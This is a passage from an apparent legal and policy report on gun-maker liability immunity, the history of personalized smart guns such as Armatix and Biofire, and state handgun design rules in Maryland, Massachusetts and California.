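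The industry objected that New York was using legislation to win what it had failed to win in court. In 2005, Congress had accused cities of the reverse, using courts to get around legislatures. A better legal argument is that an exception for broken laws should not cover a statute whose main command is to act reasonably, since that comes close to the negligence rule Congress meant to block. New York replies that its statute regulates gun companies by name, as the 2008 ruling against New York City had seemed to require.

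The federal courts have so far left New York's law in place. An appeals court upheld it on July 10, 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the industry's appeal on June 15, 2026, according to the docket in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2026). Smith & Wesson, Ruger, Beretta, Glock and SIG Sauer had joined the appeal, according to Stempel's *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won't Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have used the law against makers of "ghost guns", which have no serial numbers and are assembled by buyers from kits.

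New Jersey passed a similar law in 2022. A federal judge blocked it in January 2023, holding that it did not fit the predicate exception. An appeals court threw out that decision later that year because the industry had sued before New Jersey tried to enforce the law against anyone. Colorado followed in 2023 with standards of conduct for gun companies.

Plaintiffs can still use general laws in some courts. In November 2025, a Connecticut judge in a suit against Ruger held that a statute can qualify even if it gives victims no right to sue, according to Everytown Law's *Predicate Exception*.

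The most recent test involved Daniel Defense, a Georgia company that makes AR-15-style rifles. Karen Lowy sued it and other companies on behalf of herself and her child over a 2022 shooting in Washington, D.C. The suit concerns the company's advertising, as Knighton (2026) reported in *NRA, SAF Urge SCOTUS to Take Up Daniel Defense Case*. On February 11, 2026, a federal appeals court let the suit continue. Daniel Defense asked the Supreme Court to take up the case, with support from West Virginia, 21 other states and the NRA. The plaintiffs at first chose not to respond, but the justices requested a response on August 26, according to the docket in *Daniel Defense, LLC v. Lowy* (2026).

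Edwards (2026) took that request as a hopeful sign for the industry in *SCOTUS Signals Interest in Case Holding Gunmaker Financially Responsible for Shooting*. But on December 7, 2026, the Court declined to halt the suit (Edwards, *Supreme Court Punts on Gun Industry's Latest Legal Fight*, 2026). It turned down 15 gun cases that day, and no justice commented on any of them (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *SCOTUS Gun Watch 12/7/2026*, 2026). The refusal sets no precedent. It leaves the appeals court's ruling in force and the Mexico decision as the Supreme Court's only detailed reading of the exception.

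Many states protect the industry more than Congress does. As of early 2026, 32 states had their own immunity laws, according to Everytown Law's *Special Topic*, compared with about 28 in 2002. Many of these laws stop cities from suing, as Indiana's stopped Gary. Some also make the losing plaintiff pay the company's legal fees. Jessica Ghawi was 24 when a gunman killed her in a movie theater in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. Her parents sued companies that had sold the gunman ammunition and equipment online. They lost, and a judge ordered them to pay more than $258,000 in legal fees, later reduced to $203,000. Colorado repealed its immunity law in 2023 through an act named after their daughter.

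Repealing the federal law would not return plaintiffs to their position in the 1990s. In most of the country, these state laws would still restrict their suits, though some are broader than others.

### Whether these suits changed a gun

None of the suits described here led a maker to change a gun's design. *Adames*, *Travieso* and *Gustafson* were about design, but the plaintiffs sought damages, and judges ended all three cases before a jury could consider whether a magazine disconnect or a better indicator was a reasonable feature to expect. A settlement or verdict might have led other makers to add such features. After the dismissals, makers had reason to think they could leave them off without much legal risk in this kind of shooting.

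New York City, the Ileto plaintiffs and the Sandy Hook families mostly objected to how companies sold or advertised their guns. The Sandy Hook settlement gave the families money from Remington's insurers and the right to publish some of the company's internal documents. Remington had already gone bankrupt and sold its businesses, so it had no rifles left to redesign. Other makers may have toned down their advertising to avoid a similar suit, but this would not have changed the design of their rifles.

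Lawyers have looked for bad sales and bad advertisements partly because the exception requires a violation of a law on "sale or marketing". A law that forbids the sale of handguns without a particular safety feature would probably count as a law on sales, so victims could sue a maker that knowingly ignored it. Suits over how easily criminals can convert Glock pistols to automatic fire come closer to challenging design directly, using nuisance law and the newer state statutes.

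### What immunity did to gun design

The available research measures sales instead of design. Gius (2024), in *The Impact of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*, tested whether Americans bought more guns after the law passed. He used yearly data for all 50 states from 1999 to 2016, or 900 observations. No official count of gun sales exists, so he used federal background checks on buyers as a substitute. His model was

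*checks per 1,000 people* = *state effect* + *year effect* + *β* × *X* + *error*

The state effect captures lasting differences between states, and the year effect captures whatever changed nationwide in a given year. The variables in *X* include income, education, unemployment, hunting licenses, the president's party and whether the immunity law was in force, and *β* gives the weight of each.

Gius found that the law was associated with about 41 more background checks per 1,000 people each year, more than half the average of 76. Handgun checks rose by about 42 per 1,000, and checks for rifles and shotguns did not change significantly. He suggested that gun makers might have marketed more aggressively once they feared fewer lawsuits, and that the extra handguns might have led to more deaths, but he tested neither idea.

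The study's design cannot support its conclusion. The immunity law took effect in every state on the same day, so there were no states without it to serve as a comparison. A full set of year effects would absorb every nationwide change, including the law and changes in the president's party, so the model could not estimate the effect of either. Since Gius reports estimates for both, the model must have left out some of the year effects, and the size of each estimate depends on which years it omitted.

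Gun sales rose sharply around Barack Obama's election in 2008, partly because buyers feared new restrictions. Gius controls for the president's party, but that variable has the same weakness. Background checks are also an imperfect measure of sales, as he acknowledges, because a person who passes one can buy several guns or none. His handgun average appears to be the total minus rifles and shotguns. That remainder can include checks for gun permits, which involve no sale, and it accounts for nearly all of the growth after 2005.

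No published study seems to have counted the safety features on new guns before and after 2005. A useful count would record, for each year, the share of new pistol models with a magazine disconnect, a loaded-chamber indicator and a firing-pin block. If immunity weakened the incentive to build safer guns, magazine disconnects and loaded-chamber indicators should have become rarer than they would have been without the law, because it blocks many claims over their absence. Firing-pin blocks should have been unaffected, since plaintiffs can still sue when a dropped gun goes off. State design rules would complicate the comparison, because a maker may add a feature nationwide to satisfy one large state.

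Without such a count, the debate rests on arguments about incentives. Blocher and Buccafusco argue that the law removed the pressure of lawsuits, which helps make other industries safer, after Congress had already removed the pressure of regulation by excluding guns from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority. They point out that makers of flammable pajamas and of tampons linked to toxic shock syndrome improved their products once they faced lawsuits. In the earlier formula, the immunity law sets *r*, the share of victims' losses that the maker expects to pay, close to zero for crimes and for many careless shootings. A maker will then add a safety feature only if the extra sales cover its cost. Everytown Law says the law also discouraged victims from suing for nearly two decades, even where an exception might have applied.

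The industry replies that the law mainly restated rules that courts already followed. Congress declared in 2005 that the suits by cities and victims had no "foundation in hundreds of years of the common law". Much of the record before 2005 supports the industry's claim, since *Hamilton*, Chicago's suit and most of the other cities' suits had failed. The law still allows ordinary defect suits, including the many over SIG Sauer's P320 pistol. On this view, makers have the same incentive as before to build guns that do not fire by accident, and the law removed only the threat of paying for other people's crimes.

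The 2005 law did change something, though. The Ohio and Indiana supreme courts had allowed claims over missing safety features to proceed in 2002 and 2003, so the question was unsettled when Congress acted. The sole-cause rule also departs from the ordinary law on foreseeable misuse. Forgetting that a round is in the chamber is a foreseeable mistake, and gunmakers have sold magazine disconnects for about a century to guard against it.

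Immunity probably had a smaller effect on design than its critics suggest. The suits it ended had never produced a verdict that changed a gun, and their one large result, Smith & Wesson's agreement, was never enforced. Immunity removed the chance of more such agreements, which other plaintiffs might have enforced. But makers also had reason to fear their customers more than the courts. After the boycott of Smith & Wesson, a rival might have refused to add a magazine disconnect or an electronic lock even without immunity.

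## Personalized guns

A personalized gun fires only for its authorized user, which could keep a toddler, a suicidal teenager or a thief from firing it. Companies were working on these guns both before and after Congress passed the 2005 law, so their history can help show how much immunity mattered. Colt, Smith & Wesson and a subsidiary of the shotgun maker Mossberg all built prototypes, but none ever sold one. In August 2024 a Colorado startup, Biofire, announced that it had shipped its first personalized pistols to customers.

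### How the gun recognizes its user

Nearly every personalized gun design has two parts in common, according to *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (Greene, 2013), a survey for the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research arm. One part identifies the user. The other, a small motor, solenoid or similar device, physically blocks the firing mechanism until the first confirms that the user is authorized. A switch in the grip usually turns on the electronics when someone picks up the gun, and the check takes a fraction of a second.

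The oldest method uses a token, such as a ring, wristband or watch. The gun sends out a short-range radio signal, the token returns a code, and the gun unlocks if the code matches one in its memory. This works with gloves on, and some tokens need no battery because the gun's signal powers them. But an owner who leaves the token in a drawer cannot fire the gun. And because the gun checks only for the token, anyone who holds the gun close enough to it can shoot, including a thief who has taken both.

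A fingerprint sensor on the grip compares the user's print with stored ones. The owner has no device to carry or code to remember, but the sensor doesn't work through gloves, and many buyers worry that it will fail if their hands are wet or dirty. Face recognition uses a camera on the back of the gun, which needs a clear view of the user's face. Biofire's pistol has both sensors and unlocks as soon as either one recognizes the user, even if the other fails.

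Each method can fail by refusing the owner or by accepting a stranger, and designers can reduce one error by tolerating more of the other. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tried to identify people by the pressure of their grip. Even though they were willing to accept a stranger one time in ten, they did not meet their goal of refusing the owner only once in 10,000 attempts.

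Designers also have to decide what happens when the battery dies. A shotgun prototype from the Georgia company Safe Gun Technology stayed locked, which suits a parent but worries someone who keeps a gun for emergencies. A pistol from the Belgian company FN locked only after its electronics detected an unauthorized user, so a dead battery would presumably have left it ready to fire.

### Federal money and the first prototypes

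Federal research on personalized guns began with the problem of attackers using police officers' guns against them. Between 1979 and 1992, attackers killed 182 officers with the officers' own or a colleague's service gun, 16 percent of all officers killed. In 1994 Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research center, began studying guns that would not work for an attacker. It surveyed more than 300 officers, who raised reliability almost three times as often as any other concern. Sandia turned this into a requirement that the technology "must not significantly reduce the reliability" of the gun.

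NIJ then paid companies and universities to build prototypes. Its grants totaled more than $11.1 million by the mid-2000s, and a sister agency added $1.5 million.

| Company | How the gun recognized its user | Federal grants for a prototype | Where the work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colt | Wristband sending a coded magnetic signal | $500,079 | 2000, with two prototypes too fragile for reliability tests |
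| iGun Technology, a Mossberg subsidiary | Ring with a radio tag | None; NIJ supported testing | Finished by 1999, shelved by 2002 |
| Smith & Wesson | PIN code, then fingerprint, then light reflected from the skin | $3,673,361 | 2005, with two of 50 planned prototypes delivered |
| FN Manufacturing | Ring with a radio tag | $2,606,156 | 2006, with four prototypes |

Colt had already spent $1 million of its own on an earlier version. The new one took half a second to unlock, twice as long as Colt wanted. Some of its load-bearing parts were unhardened, and test firing damaged both guns, one beyond repair. NIJ had expected to buy 20 more for trials at two police academies, but Colt dropped the project.

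Mossberg's shotgun was much closer to a product. It unlocked in under a quarter of a second, and only when the ring was within two inches. It passed a 3,000-round endurance test, and its one failure in the company's own trials came when mud jammed the ordinary mechanical parts. iGun made components for about 50 guns, then hired a marketing firm, which found that people liked the idea but few would buy the gun. Jonathan Mossberg, who led the project, also told interviewers that his family's company did not want to risk a boycott, according to Smoking Gun.

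Sources differ on when Smith & Wesson stopped working on personalized guns. Blocher and Buccafusco date its withdrawal to 2000, the year of its agreement with the Clinton administration, in which it pledged to spend 2 percent of its firearms revenue on the technology. But Greene lists federal grants through 2005, and the company's financial accounts for the year to April 2002 show federal money for an electronic gun. The company seems to have kept working through the boycott while its customers were less attentive. It reported firing more than 60,000 rounds of electronically ignited ammunition without trouble, but fitting reliable user recognition into a pistol proved harder.

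FN set the clearest targets. Its gun had to recognize the owner at least 99.95 percent of the time and reject strangers at least 95 percent of the time. Its prototypes made no recognition errors in 150 checks, and Greene treats the targets as met, but 150 checks are too few to show this. A gun that failed to recognize its owner 1 percent of the time would still have a 22 percent chance of getting through 150 attempts without an error (0.99^150 ≈ 0.22). To demonstrate 99.95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, FN would have needed about 6,000 attempts without a failure. In firing tests, a loose screw also caused one prototype to start working for an unauthorized user after 600 rounds, and FN found that a hard blow to the side of the gun could override the lock. FN stopped the work when its grants ended.

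Another project, at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, received $4 million in federal money and measured how a person's grip changes during the first part of a trigger pull. By 2009 the institute reported recognizing authorized users about 97 percent of the time. At that rate, a pistol would fail to recognize its owner about three times in 100, which is too often for a gun meant for self-defense.

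President Obama ordered Greene's review after the Sandy Hook shooting. Greene judged three products ready or nearly ready for production: Mossberg's shotgun, a fingerprint lock for pistols from Kodiak Industries of Utah, and a pistol from the German company Armatix. None was on sale in the United States. The gunmakers' trade association, NSSF, responded in *U.S. Justice Dept. Agrees* (2013) that the government had confirmed that smart guns did not exist, and complained that the review relied on company marketing materials. The complaint is partly fair, because Greene's staff fired a few rounds but did not test the products independently, and he acknowledged that nobody had published data on the overall reliability of such guns. In 2016 the Obama administration followed up with baseline specifications, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Agencies Announce Baseline Specifications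 for Smart Gun Technology*.

### New Jersey's mandate

New Jersey tried to create a market for personalized handguns with its Childproof Handgun Law of 2002. The law provided that once a personalized handgun had been on the market for three years, dealers in the state could sell no other kind of new handgun. A gun counted as on the market once its maker had delivered it to a dealer in any state.

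The legislators meant this as a reward. The first company to succeed would have had the state's market for new handguns largely to itself until its competitors caught up or paid to use its patents. The bill's chief sponsor said in early 2003 that "we have helped spawn the technology".

But the reward was limited to New Jersey, and a company or dealer in any state could start the three-year countdown to a ban on ordinary handguns there by putting a personalized handgun on sale. Gun owners who would otherwise have ignored a product they did not want now had a reason to keep it out of every shop. The NRA said it objected only to the government forcing the technology on buyers, not to the technology itself. The New Jersey law made that distinction hard to maintain, because selling the gun would have triggered the mandate.

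### Armatix

Armatix ran into this problem with its iP1 pistol, which worked with a digital watch. The owner typed a five-digit PIN into the watch and chose how long the gun would stay active, up to eight hours. The pistol then fired only within 10 inches of the watch according to Fortune (2015), or 15 inches according to Greene.

Armatix had already changed the iP1's design to meet a federal import rule. Imported pistols must score at least 75 points on a form that the federal firearms bureau uses to decide whether a gun is suitable for sport, and the iP1 at first fell short. Armatix welded the gun's internal parts into a single receiver and enlarged the window that served as a loaded-chamber indicator. The revised gun scored 80 points in December 2011, and the bureau cleared it for import.

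In 2014 two dealers tried to sell the Armatix iP1. The Oak Tree Gun Club in California agreed to stock the pistol, but gun-rights supporters called for a boycott and published the club owner's personal details. The club removed every mention of Armatix and denied ever having sold the gun. In Maryland, a store owner who planned to stock it received death threats. A third dealer, in Nebraska, later sold the iP1 over the internet to other licensed dealers. He told *Fortune* he had sold some but would not say how many or let the magazine print his last name.

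The gun also had ordinary commercial weaknesses. It fired .22 caliber ammunition, which many owners consider too weak for self-defense, and cost nearly $1,800, at least three times as much as many pistols. By May 2015 Armatix was restructuring under court protection, according to a second report in Fortune (2015). The company still hoped to sell a 9 mm model to police.

In 2017 a hacker showed at the DEF CON security conference that the iP1's lock could be defeated. The Boise Gun Club's history of smart guns lists the demonstration alongside the company's bankruptcy. The demonstration badly damaged the case for the gun as protection against thieves, who have time and a motive to look for a way around a lock. It mattered less for small children, since a lock that an expert can defeat may still stop a four-year-old.

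### Biofire

New Jersey abandoned its ban in 2019. Under the amended law, the state keeps a list of approved personalized handguns, and each dealer must stock at least one approved model within 60 days, according to Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric 'Smart Gun' reaches pre-orders*. Dealers may still sell ordinary handguns.

Biofire's founder, Kai Kloepfer, still refused to submit his 9 mm pistol for the list. Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024) reports that he raised $14 million in 2022, began taking orders in April 2023 and announced on August 6, 2024 that the first guns had shipped. Bearing Arms' *Biofire and the politics of "smart" guns* (2023) notes that he also supported a lawsuit against California's handgun rules, which kept his pistol out of the state because it lacked required features. One was microstamping,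 which marks each fired cartridge with a code identifying the gun. The law was meant to promote safer handguns, but it blocked the only personalized pistol from a well-funded company.

The Maryland Department of State Police's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025), the yearly report of the board that approves handguns for sale in that state, gives the most detailed official account. The board approved Biofire's pistol in December 2024, finding that it met the state's criteria but declining to say that it was safer than any other gun. The pistol started at $1,499, more than twice the price of a regular gun according to Biometric Update, and was sold only on Biofire's website. It is large and heavy, needs charging and has no holster, so it is mainly for home use.

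Some board members doubted the technology itself. Biofire either had no independent tests of the gun's security and reliability or would not disclose them. The trigger is electronic, so the board worried that someone might alter the software to bypass the lock or make the pistol fire automatically. It also objected to Biofire's suggestion that owners could leave the gun out in a living room, which might conflict with Maryland's storage law and encourage carelessness. These concerns are reasonable, though none is evidence that the gun has failed. Biofire says it has tested the gun in heat, cold and water, according to WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition is now for sale*.

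Biofire claims thousands of customers but has published no sales figures. If it has sold 3,000 guns at the base price, its revenue would be about $4.5 million. Biofire has raised roughly $40 million from investors, according to Boise Gun Club. In 2026 it was still promoting the same 9 mm pistol at GunCon, a firearms show, where Luke C. called it the first of its kind to reach the market (*Biofire's Fire-By-Wire 9mm Smart Gun*, 2026). A Kansas company also sells a $3,495 personalized pistol that works with a ring. As of June 2025, the Maryland board knew of no major gunmaker with public plans to develop a personalized gun.

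### What buyers told the pollsters

Each side of the argument has its own survey, and Blocher and Buccafusco report the results of both.

| | Industry poll, 2013 | Johns Hopkins survey, published 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | NSSF, the gunmakers' trade association | Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health |
| What it asked about | Willingness to buy a "smart gun" | Willingness to buy a "childproof gun", if the person were buying a new handgun |
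| Willing | 14% | 59% |
| Other answers | 74% worried about the reliability of battery-powered fingerprint or radio systems | 23% undecided, 18% unwilling |

The wording probably explains much of the gap. The Hopkins question used a word that appeals to parents and asked people to imagine they had already decided to buy a handgun. The industry's question about batteries prompted people to think about the gun failing. Neither question included a price. The Hopkins researchers pointed out that gunmakers had paid for the 2013 poll, and the NSSF accused the researchers of promoting gun control.

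Gun owners were less enthusiastic than the public in the Hopkins survey, and only about four in ten of them were willing to buy a smart gun. In 2019, Johns Hopkins reported that most gun owners in another survey supported the sale of smart guns but were unlikely to buy one. In that survey, 70 percent worried about whether the technology would work and 56 percent about its cost. This matches what Mossberg's marketing firm found years earlier.

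Blocher and Buccafusco reply that a company needs only enough customers to make a profit, not most gun owners. One percent of a $10 billion industry would be $100 million a year. This is a fair answer to anyone who cites the 14 percent figure as proof that there is no market. But people often tell pollsters they would buy something and then don't. In 2020, 71 percent of Americans expressed interest in buying an electric car, but very few were buying them. Biofire's sales figures would be better evidence than either poll, but the company has not released them.

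### Why no large maker sells one

Technical difficulty explains some of the failures. Colt's and FN's guns were not ready, and the federal grants were small for the task. The grants were spread over about 15 years and several competing designs, and totaled less than a third of what Biofire has reportedly raised. But Mossberg's shotgun worked well by the company's own account and still never went on sale. A buyer may reasonably refuse to pay twice as much for a gun with an extra way to fail, so reliability remained a commercial problem even where engineers had made progress.

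Scarce capital is a better explanation for the startups than for the large makers. Many investment funds exclude weapons, and many investors prefer software to hardware because software is cheaper to expand. Investors also could not get their money back in the usual way, by selling the startup to a larger company, because the large gunmakers did not want the technology. Smith & Wesson told one reporter, "We are a manufacturing company, not a technology company." Biometric Update's *Biometric smart gun maker raises $14 million and plans hiring spree* reports that a Founders Fund partner had considered smart guns a bad investment before the fund led Biofire's 2022 funding round.

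The dates do not fit well with Blocher and Buccafusco's argument that the backlash against New Jersey's mandate did much to scare the established makers out of the business. Colt quit two years before New Jersey passed the law, and Smith & Wesson kept working on personalized guns for about three years afterward. Blocher and Buccafusco concede that the mandate's effect is hard to measure. It did make Armatix a target, and an industry lobbyist told *National Review* in 2014 that makers were reluctant to invest because gun-control advocates wanted to make the technology compulsory. But New Jersey dropped the ban in 2019, and the large makers had not come back by 2025.

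The fear of a boycott fits the record better. It was already strong in 2000, when customers boycotted Smith & Wesson, and it does not depend on any one state's law. It also explains why the two companies selling personalized pistols in 2025 were small. Colt or Smith & Wesson would have risked sales of all its other guns, while Biofire had no other guns to boycott. Biofire also avoided the pressure on dealers by selling directly from its website.

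### Would liability have forced adoption?

The remaining explanation is that nobody made the gunmakers pay for shootings by unauthorized users. A maker owes nothing when a thief shoots someone with a stolen pistol, and usually nothing when a teenager finds and fires a parent's gun. New Orleans based its 1998 suit on the lack of a device to stop unauthorized users from firing a gun. Smith & Wesson promised to build such a device only when it was facing similar suits.

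Even full liability might not have led makers to adopt personalized guns. Biofire's pistol costs at least $750 more than a regular one. If personalization added $750 to the cost of making each gun, a maker paying for every injury would gain by adding it only if it prevented $1 million in losses for every 1,333 guns sold. The price gap overstates the production cost, since Biofire builds few guns and has to recover its research spending. Still, personalization costs far more than Ruger's $1.93 transfer bar, and a maker would also have to allow for sales lost to customers who refused to buy personalized guns.

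Liability could also discourage a maker from selling its first personalized gun. A plaintiff with a design claim usually has to point to a safer alternative design. As long as nobody sells a personalized gun, the maker can say that the technology is unproven. If the maker sells one, the plaintiff's lawyer can show it to the jury and ask why the company's other pistols lack the same lock.

Suppose a gun maker faces 40 claims a year, each worth $1 million, over shootings by children and thieves. It expects to lose 5 percent of them if no personalized gun is on the market and 20 percent if one is. Selling a personalized gun would earn the maker $3 million a year.

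| Invented case | Expected losses without the new model | Expected losses with it | Result of selling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker can be sued, no rival sells one | $2 million | $8 million | Loses $3 million |
| Maker can be sued, a rival already sells one | $8 million | $8 million | Gains $3 million |
| Maker is immune | 0 | 0 | Gains $3 million |

The legal risk therefore falls mainly on the first company to sell a personalized gun. Once that company has proved the design feasible, its rivals can no longer protect themselves by holding back, and liability starts to push the whole industry toward adoption. A startup can safely go first because it has no ordinary pistols to defend in court.

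The evidence that gunmakers reasoned this way is indirect. Ruger and Remington both avoided presenting a better new gun in a way that would admit a flaw in the old one. But nothing in the accounts of Colt, Mossberg or Smith & Wesson shows a lawyer advising against a personalized gun for this reason. The companies' fear of how customers would react is better documented.

The dates cast doubt on the claim that immunity caused the stall. Colt left the field in 2000, when the cities' suits were at their height, and Mossberg had shelved its shotgun by 2002. Smith & Wesson stopped in the year the law passed, and FN delivered its last prototypes 11 months later, but in both cases the federal grants ended at the same time. No personalized gun went on sale between 1998 and 2005, when the threat of lawsuits was strongest.

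Supporters of liability can answer that makers saw immunity coming. State bans on city suits were spreading and the industry was lobbying Congress for a national one, so a company had less reason to spend money on a feature that courts might never require. That could have weakened Smith & Wesson's interest during its last few years of research, though it is a poor explanation for Colt. Immunity could also help explain why no large maker returned to personalized guns after 2005. By then engineers had better sensors and batteries, and lawsuits might have given the industry a reason to try again.

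But immunity should have made it legally safer to sell a personalized gun, at least where crimes were concerned, and still no large maker sold one in the next 20 years. Customers' hostility is a simpler explanation than fear of helping plaintiffs, because it fits the periods both before and after immunity.

Some of the legal risk remained after the 2005 law. Where courts follow the California ruling on the police officer's three-year-old son, the family of a very young child can still bring a design claim. Such a family can now point to Biofire's pistol, which is on sale, as the safer alternative. A defendant could reply that the pistol costs twice as much, is too bulky to carry and has no published independent tests.

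## State rules on handgun design

A few states set design requirements that a handgun must meet before a dealer can sell it. These rules are a useful comparison with lawsuits because a maker that ignores one loses its sales in that state, and no victim has to prove a defect. Maryland replaced liability with a rule within three years. Massachusetts used its consumer-protection law. California required specific safety features, so its record is the most informative about how companies respond.

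### Maryland's approved list

Olen Kelley was working in a Maryland grocery store when a robber shot him in the chest with a small revolver designed by the West German company Rohm. He sued Rohm, and a federal court asked Maryland's highest court whether a gunmaker could be liable for such a crime. *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc.* (Eldridge, 1985) held that it generally could not, because a gun that shoots the person it is aimed at has worked as intended. The opinion compared guns to cars. A car is not defective just because a driver runs down a pedestrian with it, but it might be if its gasoline tank is placed where it can explode in a rear-end crash.

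The court then made an exception for "Saturday Night Specials", slang for small, cheap, badly made handguns. It held that anyone who made or sold one was strictly liable if a criminal shot an innocent person with it. The judges reasoned that such guns were too inaccurate and unreliable for police work, sport or self-defense, so their makers knew or should have known that criminals would be the main users. The court took Congress's 1968 ban on importing similar guns as evidence that lawmakers already saw them as a separate category.

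Makers had no clear way to tell whether a gun was in that category. The court listed barrel length, price, materials, accuracy and several other factors, and left nearly every case to a jury. Gun-rights groups also disputed that cheap guns have no proper use. NRA-ILA (1999) quoted the criminologist Philip Cook, whom it considered anti-gun, as writing in 1981 that any gun that works for self-defense has a legitimate purpose.

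The new liability had little time to change anything. *The Implications of Kelley from the Plaintiff's Perspective* notes that, apart from Kelley's own suit, the liability covered only guns sold at retail after October 3, 1985. In 1988 the Maryland legislature abolished it and created a Handgun Roster Board to decide which handguns companies could sell in the state. Opponents forced a referendum, and voters kept the law by 927,947 votes to 663,424, according to the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1989* (1989).

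The governor's original bill called for a list of forbidden guns, as Maryland appeals judge Wilner described it in 1992. The final law instead created a list of approved guns, so a new model cannot be sold until it is added. Anyone can petition to add a gun, but the petitioner has the burden of proof, and the board must answer within 45 days (Justia's *Maryland Public Safety Section 5-405*). The board weighs qualities such as materials, workmanship, reliability and usefulness for self-protection, and may not give undue weight to any one of them (Giffords' *Design Safety Standards for Handguns in Maryland*). It approved Biofire's personalized pistol in 2024.

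The list screens out poorly made guns, but it did not originally require features that would stop a child from firing a well-made one. In 1999 three-year-old Jordan Garris found his father's Ruger pistol under a mattress and accidentally killed himself. His mother's strict-liability suit, *Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger & Company, Inc.* (Davis and Sonner 2001), divided an intermediate appeals court. Maryland's highest court rejected the suit six to one in 2002 and blamed the father's carelessness, according to NRA-ILA's *Maryland* (2002).

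A 2000 Maryland law required built-in locks on handguns made from 2003 onward. This may be another reason Smith & Wesson kept the lock in its revolvers after its agreement with the Clinton administration went unenforced.

### Massachusetts and its consumer-protection rules

In 1997 the Massachusetts attorney general issued handgun regulations under the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The state's highest court upheld them in 1999, after the industry argued that he had no power to issue them. The regulations require handguns to pass a drop test and to be hard for a five-year-old to fire, such as with a heavy trigger pull. A semiautomatic pistol must also have either a loaded-chamber indicator or a magazine disconnect.

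The regulations do not say exactly how visible an indicator must be. Glock says that a small part on the side of its pistol shows when a round is in the chamber, but the attorney general's office considers this inadequate. Glock chose to forgo the small Massachusetts market rather than add a clearer indicator, so its pistols are generally unavailable from dealers there. Gun owners and dealers complained that the standard was too vague, but a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in *Draper v. Healey* (2016).

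### California's tests and required features

California's Unsafe Handgun Act, which took effect in 2001, allows dealers to sell only handgun models on a state list, known as the roster. To get a model listed, its maker sends three guns to an independent laboratory. Each must fire 600 rounds, with no malfunction in the first 20 and no more than six in total. The laboratory then drops each gun from just over a meter onto concrete in six positions, and none may fire. The industry's voluntary test drops guns from slightly higher, but onto a rubber mat. Jimenez Arms, Bryco's successor, failed California's tests before it moved to Nevada.

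California later added requirements that applied only to semiautomatic pistols new to the list.

| Year the rule began | What a new pistol model needed |
|---|---|
| 2006 | A loaded-chamber indicator or a magazine disconnect |
| 2007 | Both, if the pistol fires centerfire ammunition, the type used in most self-defense pistols |
| 2013 | Microstamping, the code on each fired cartridge, as well |

Microstamping helps police solve shootings but does not prevent accidents. The legislature passed the rule in 2007 and delayed it until the state certified that patents did not restrict the technology. Gunmakers said the technology was unreliable and refused to use it.

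Pistols already on the list did not need the new features as long as the maker paid an annual fee and left the design essentially unchanged. The state treated an altered pistol as a new model. The law also let police officers buy unlisted guns, which opponents cite as evidence that the state does not really consider those guns unsafe.

### What the makers did

Until 2023, few companies built pistols with both a chamber load indicator and a magazine disconnect. The California Department of Justice's *Appellant's Supplemental Brief* (2025) counts 32 such pistols, from four makers, on sale before a court blocked the microstamping rule. The state's list of approved handguns then had roughly 800 entries. Most companies had found it easier to keep selling their existing models.

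After 2013, a company that added a chamber load indicator and magazine disconnect still could not put a new pistol on California's list of approved handguns without microstamping, so it gained nothing by adding them. In early 2014 Smith & Wesson and Ruger said they would not adopt microstamping and that their pistols would drop off the list as the companies updated them. Because updating a pistol could remove it from the list, companies had a reason to leave older designs alone. Glock kept selling the third generation of its pistol in California while the rest of the country bought the fourth and fifth.

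In March 2023 a federal judge blocked the microstamping rule, and makers began adding the other two features.

| Date | Semiautomatic pistols on California's list |
|---|---|
| Before the March 2023 ruling | 32 with both features, from four makers |
| April 2025 | 73 more with one or both features, bringing the total to 15 makers |
| September 3, 2026 | 25 more models added in one day |

The number of makers is better evidence than the number of models, since Biofire's two entries in September 2026 appear to differ only in color. The state's brief names Smith & Wesson, Ruger, SIG Sauer and Springfield Armory among the companies selling pistols with at least one of the features. Springfield had defended itself for about seven years against the Gustafsons' suit over a missing magazine disconnect, and won a month before the state filed its brief.

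Smith & Wesson made 20 of the 25 models added in September 2026, according to *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026), from the California Rifle & Pistol Association (CRPA), a gun-rights group. Smith & Wesson's customers had boycotted the company in 2000 over an agreement that included an indicator and an optional disconnect. But the CRPA announced the new pistols as a victory for its members, even though a new centerfire pistol still needed both features. Gun owners have less reason to punish a company for adding a feature when the state requires it of every company.

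The change may not extend beyond California. All three models SIG Sauer added in September have "CA" in their model codes, which suggests the company makes special versions for the state. CRPA's lawyers argue that almost no handgun elsewhere has both features.

### Boland v. Bonta

CRPA and several gun owners brought *Boland v. Bonta*, the suit that ended the freeze. An appeals court had upheld all three requirements in 2018, but the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* changed the test for gun laws. If the Second Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must now show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation.

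Judge Cormac Carney applied that test in March 2023 and blocked the rules on microstamping, indicators and disconnects. He held that Californians have a right to buy "state-of-the-art handguns" and that the state had found no historical tradition that justified keeping them off the market. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, restored the indicator and disconnect rules while it considered the appeal, but left the microstamping rule blocked.

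The state relies on *Duncan v. Bonta*, a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld California's ban on large-capacity magazines. The court saw early laws on gunpowder storage as a tradition of regulating a component to prevent rare but devastating harm. The state argues that a loaded chamber poses a similar hidden danger. It also compares its rules with early laws that required inspection of guns and ammunition. The inspection laws seem the closer match because they concerned product quality, while the gunpowder laws mainly governed where people kept powder. The plaintiffs reply that inspection was only quality control and that too few such laws existed to make a tradition.

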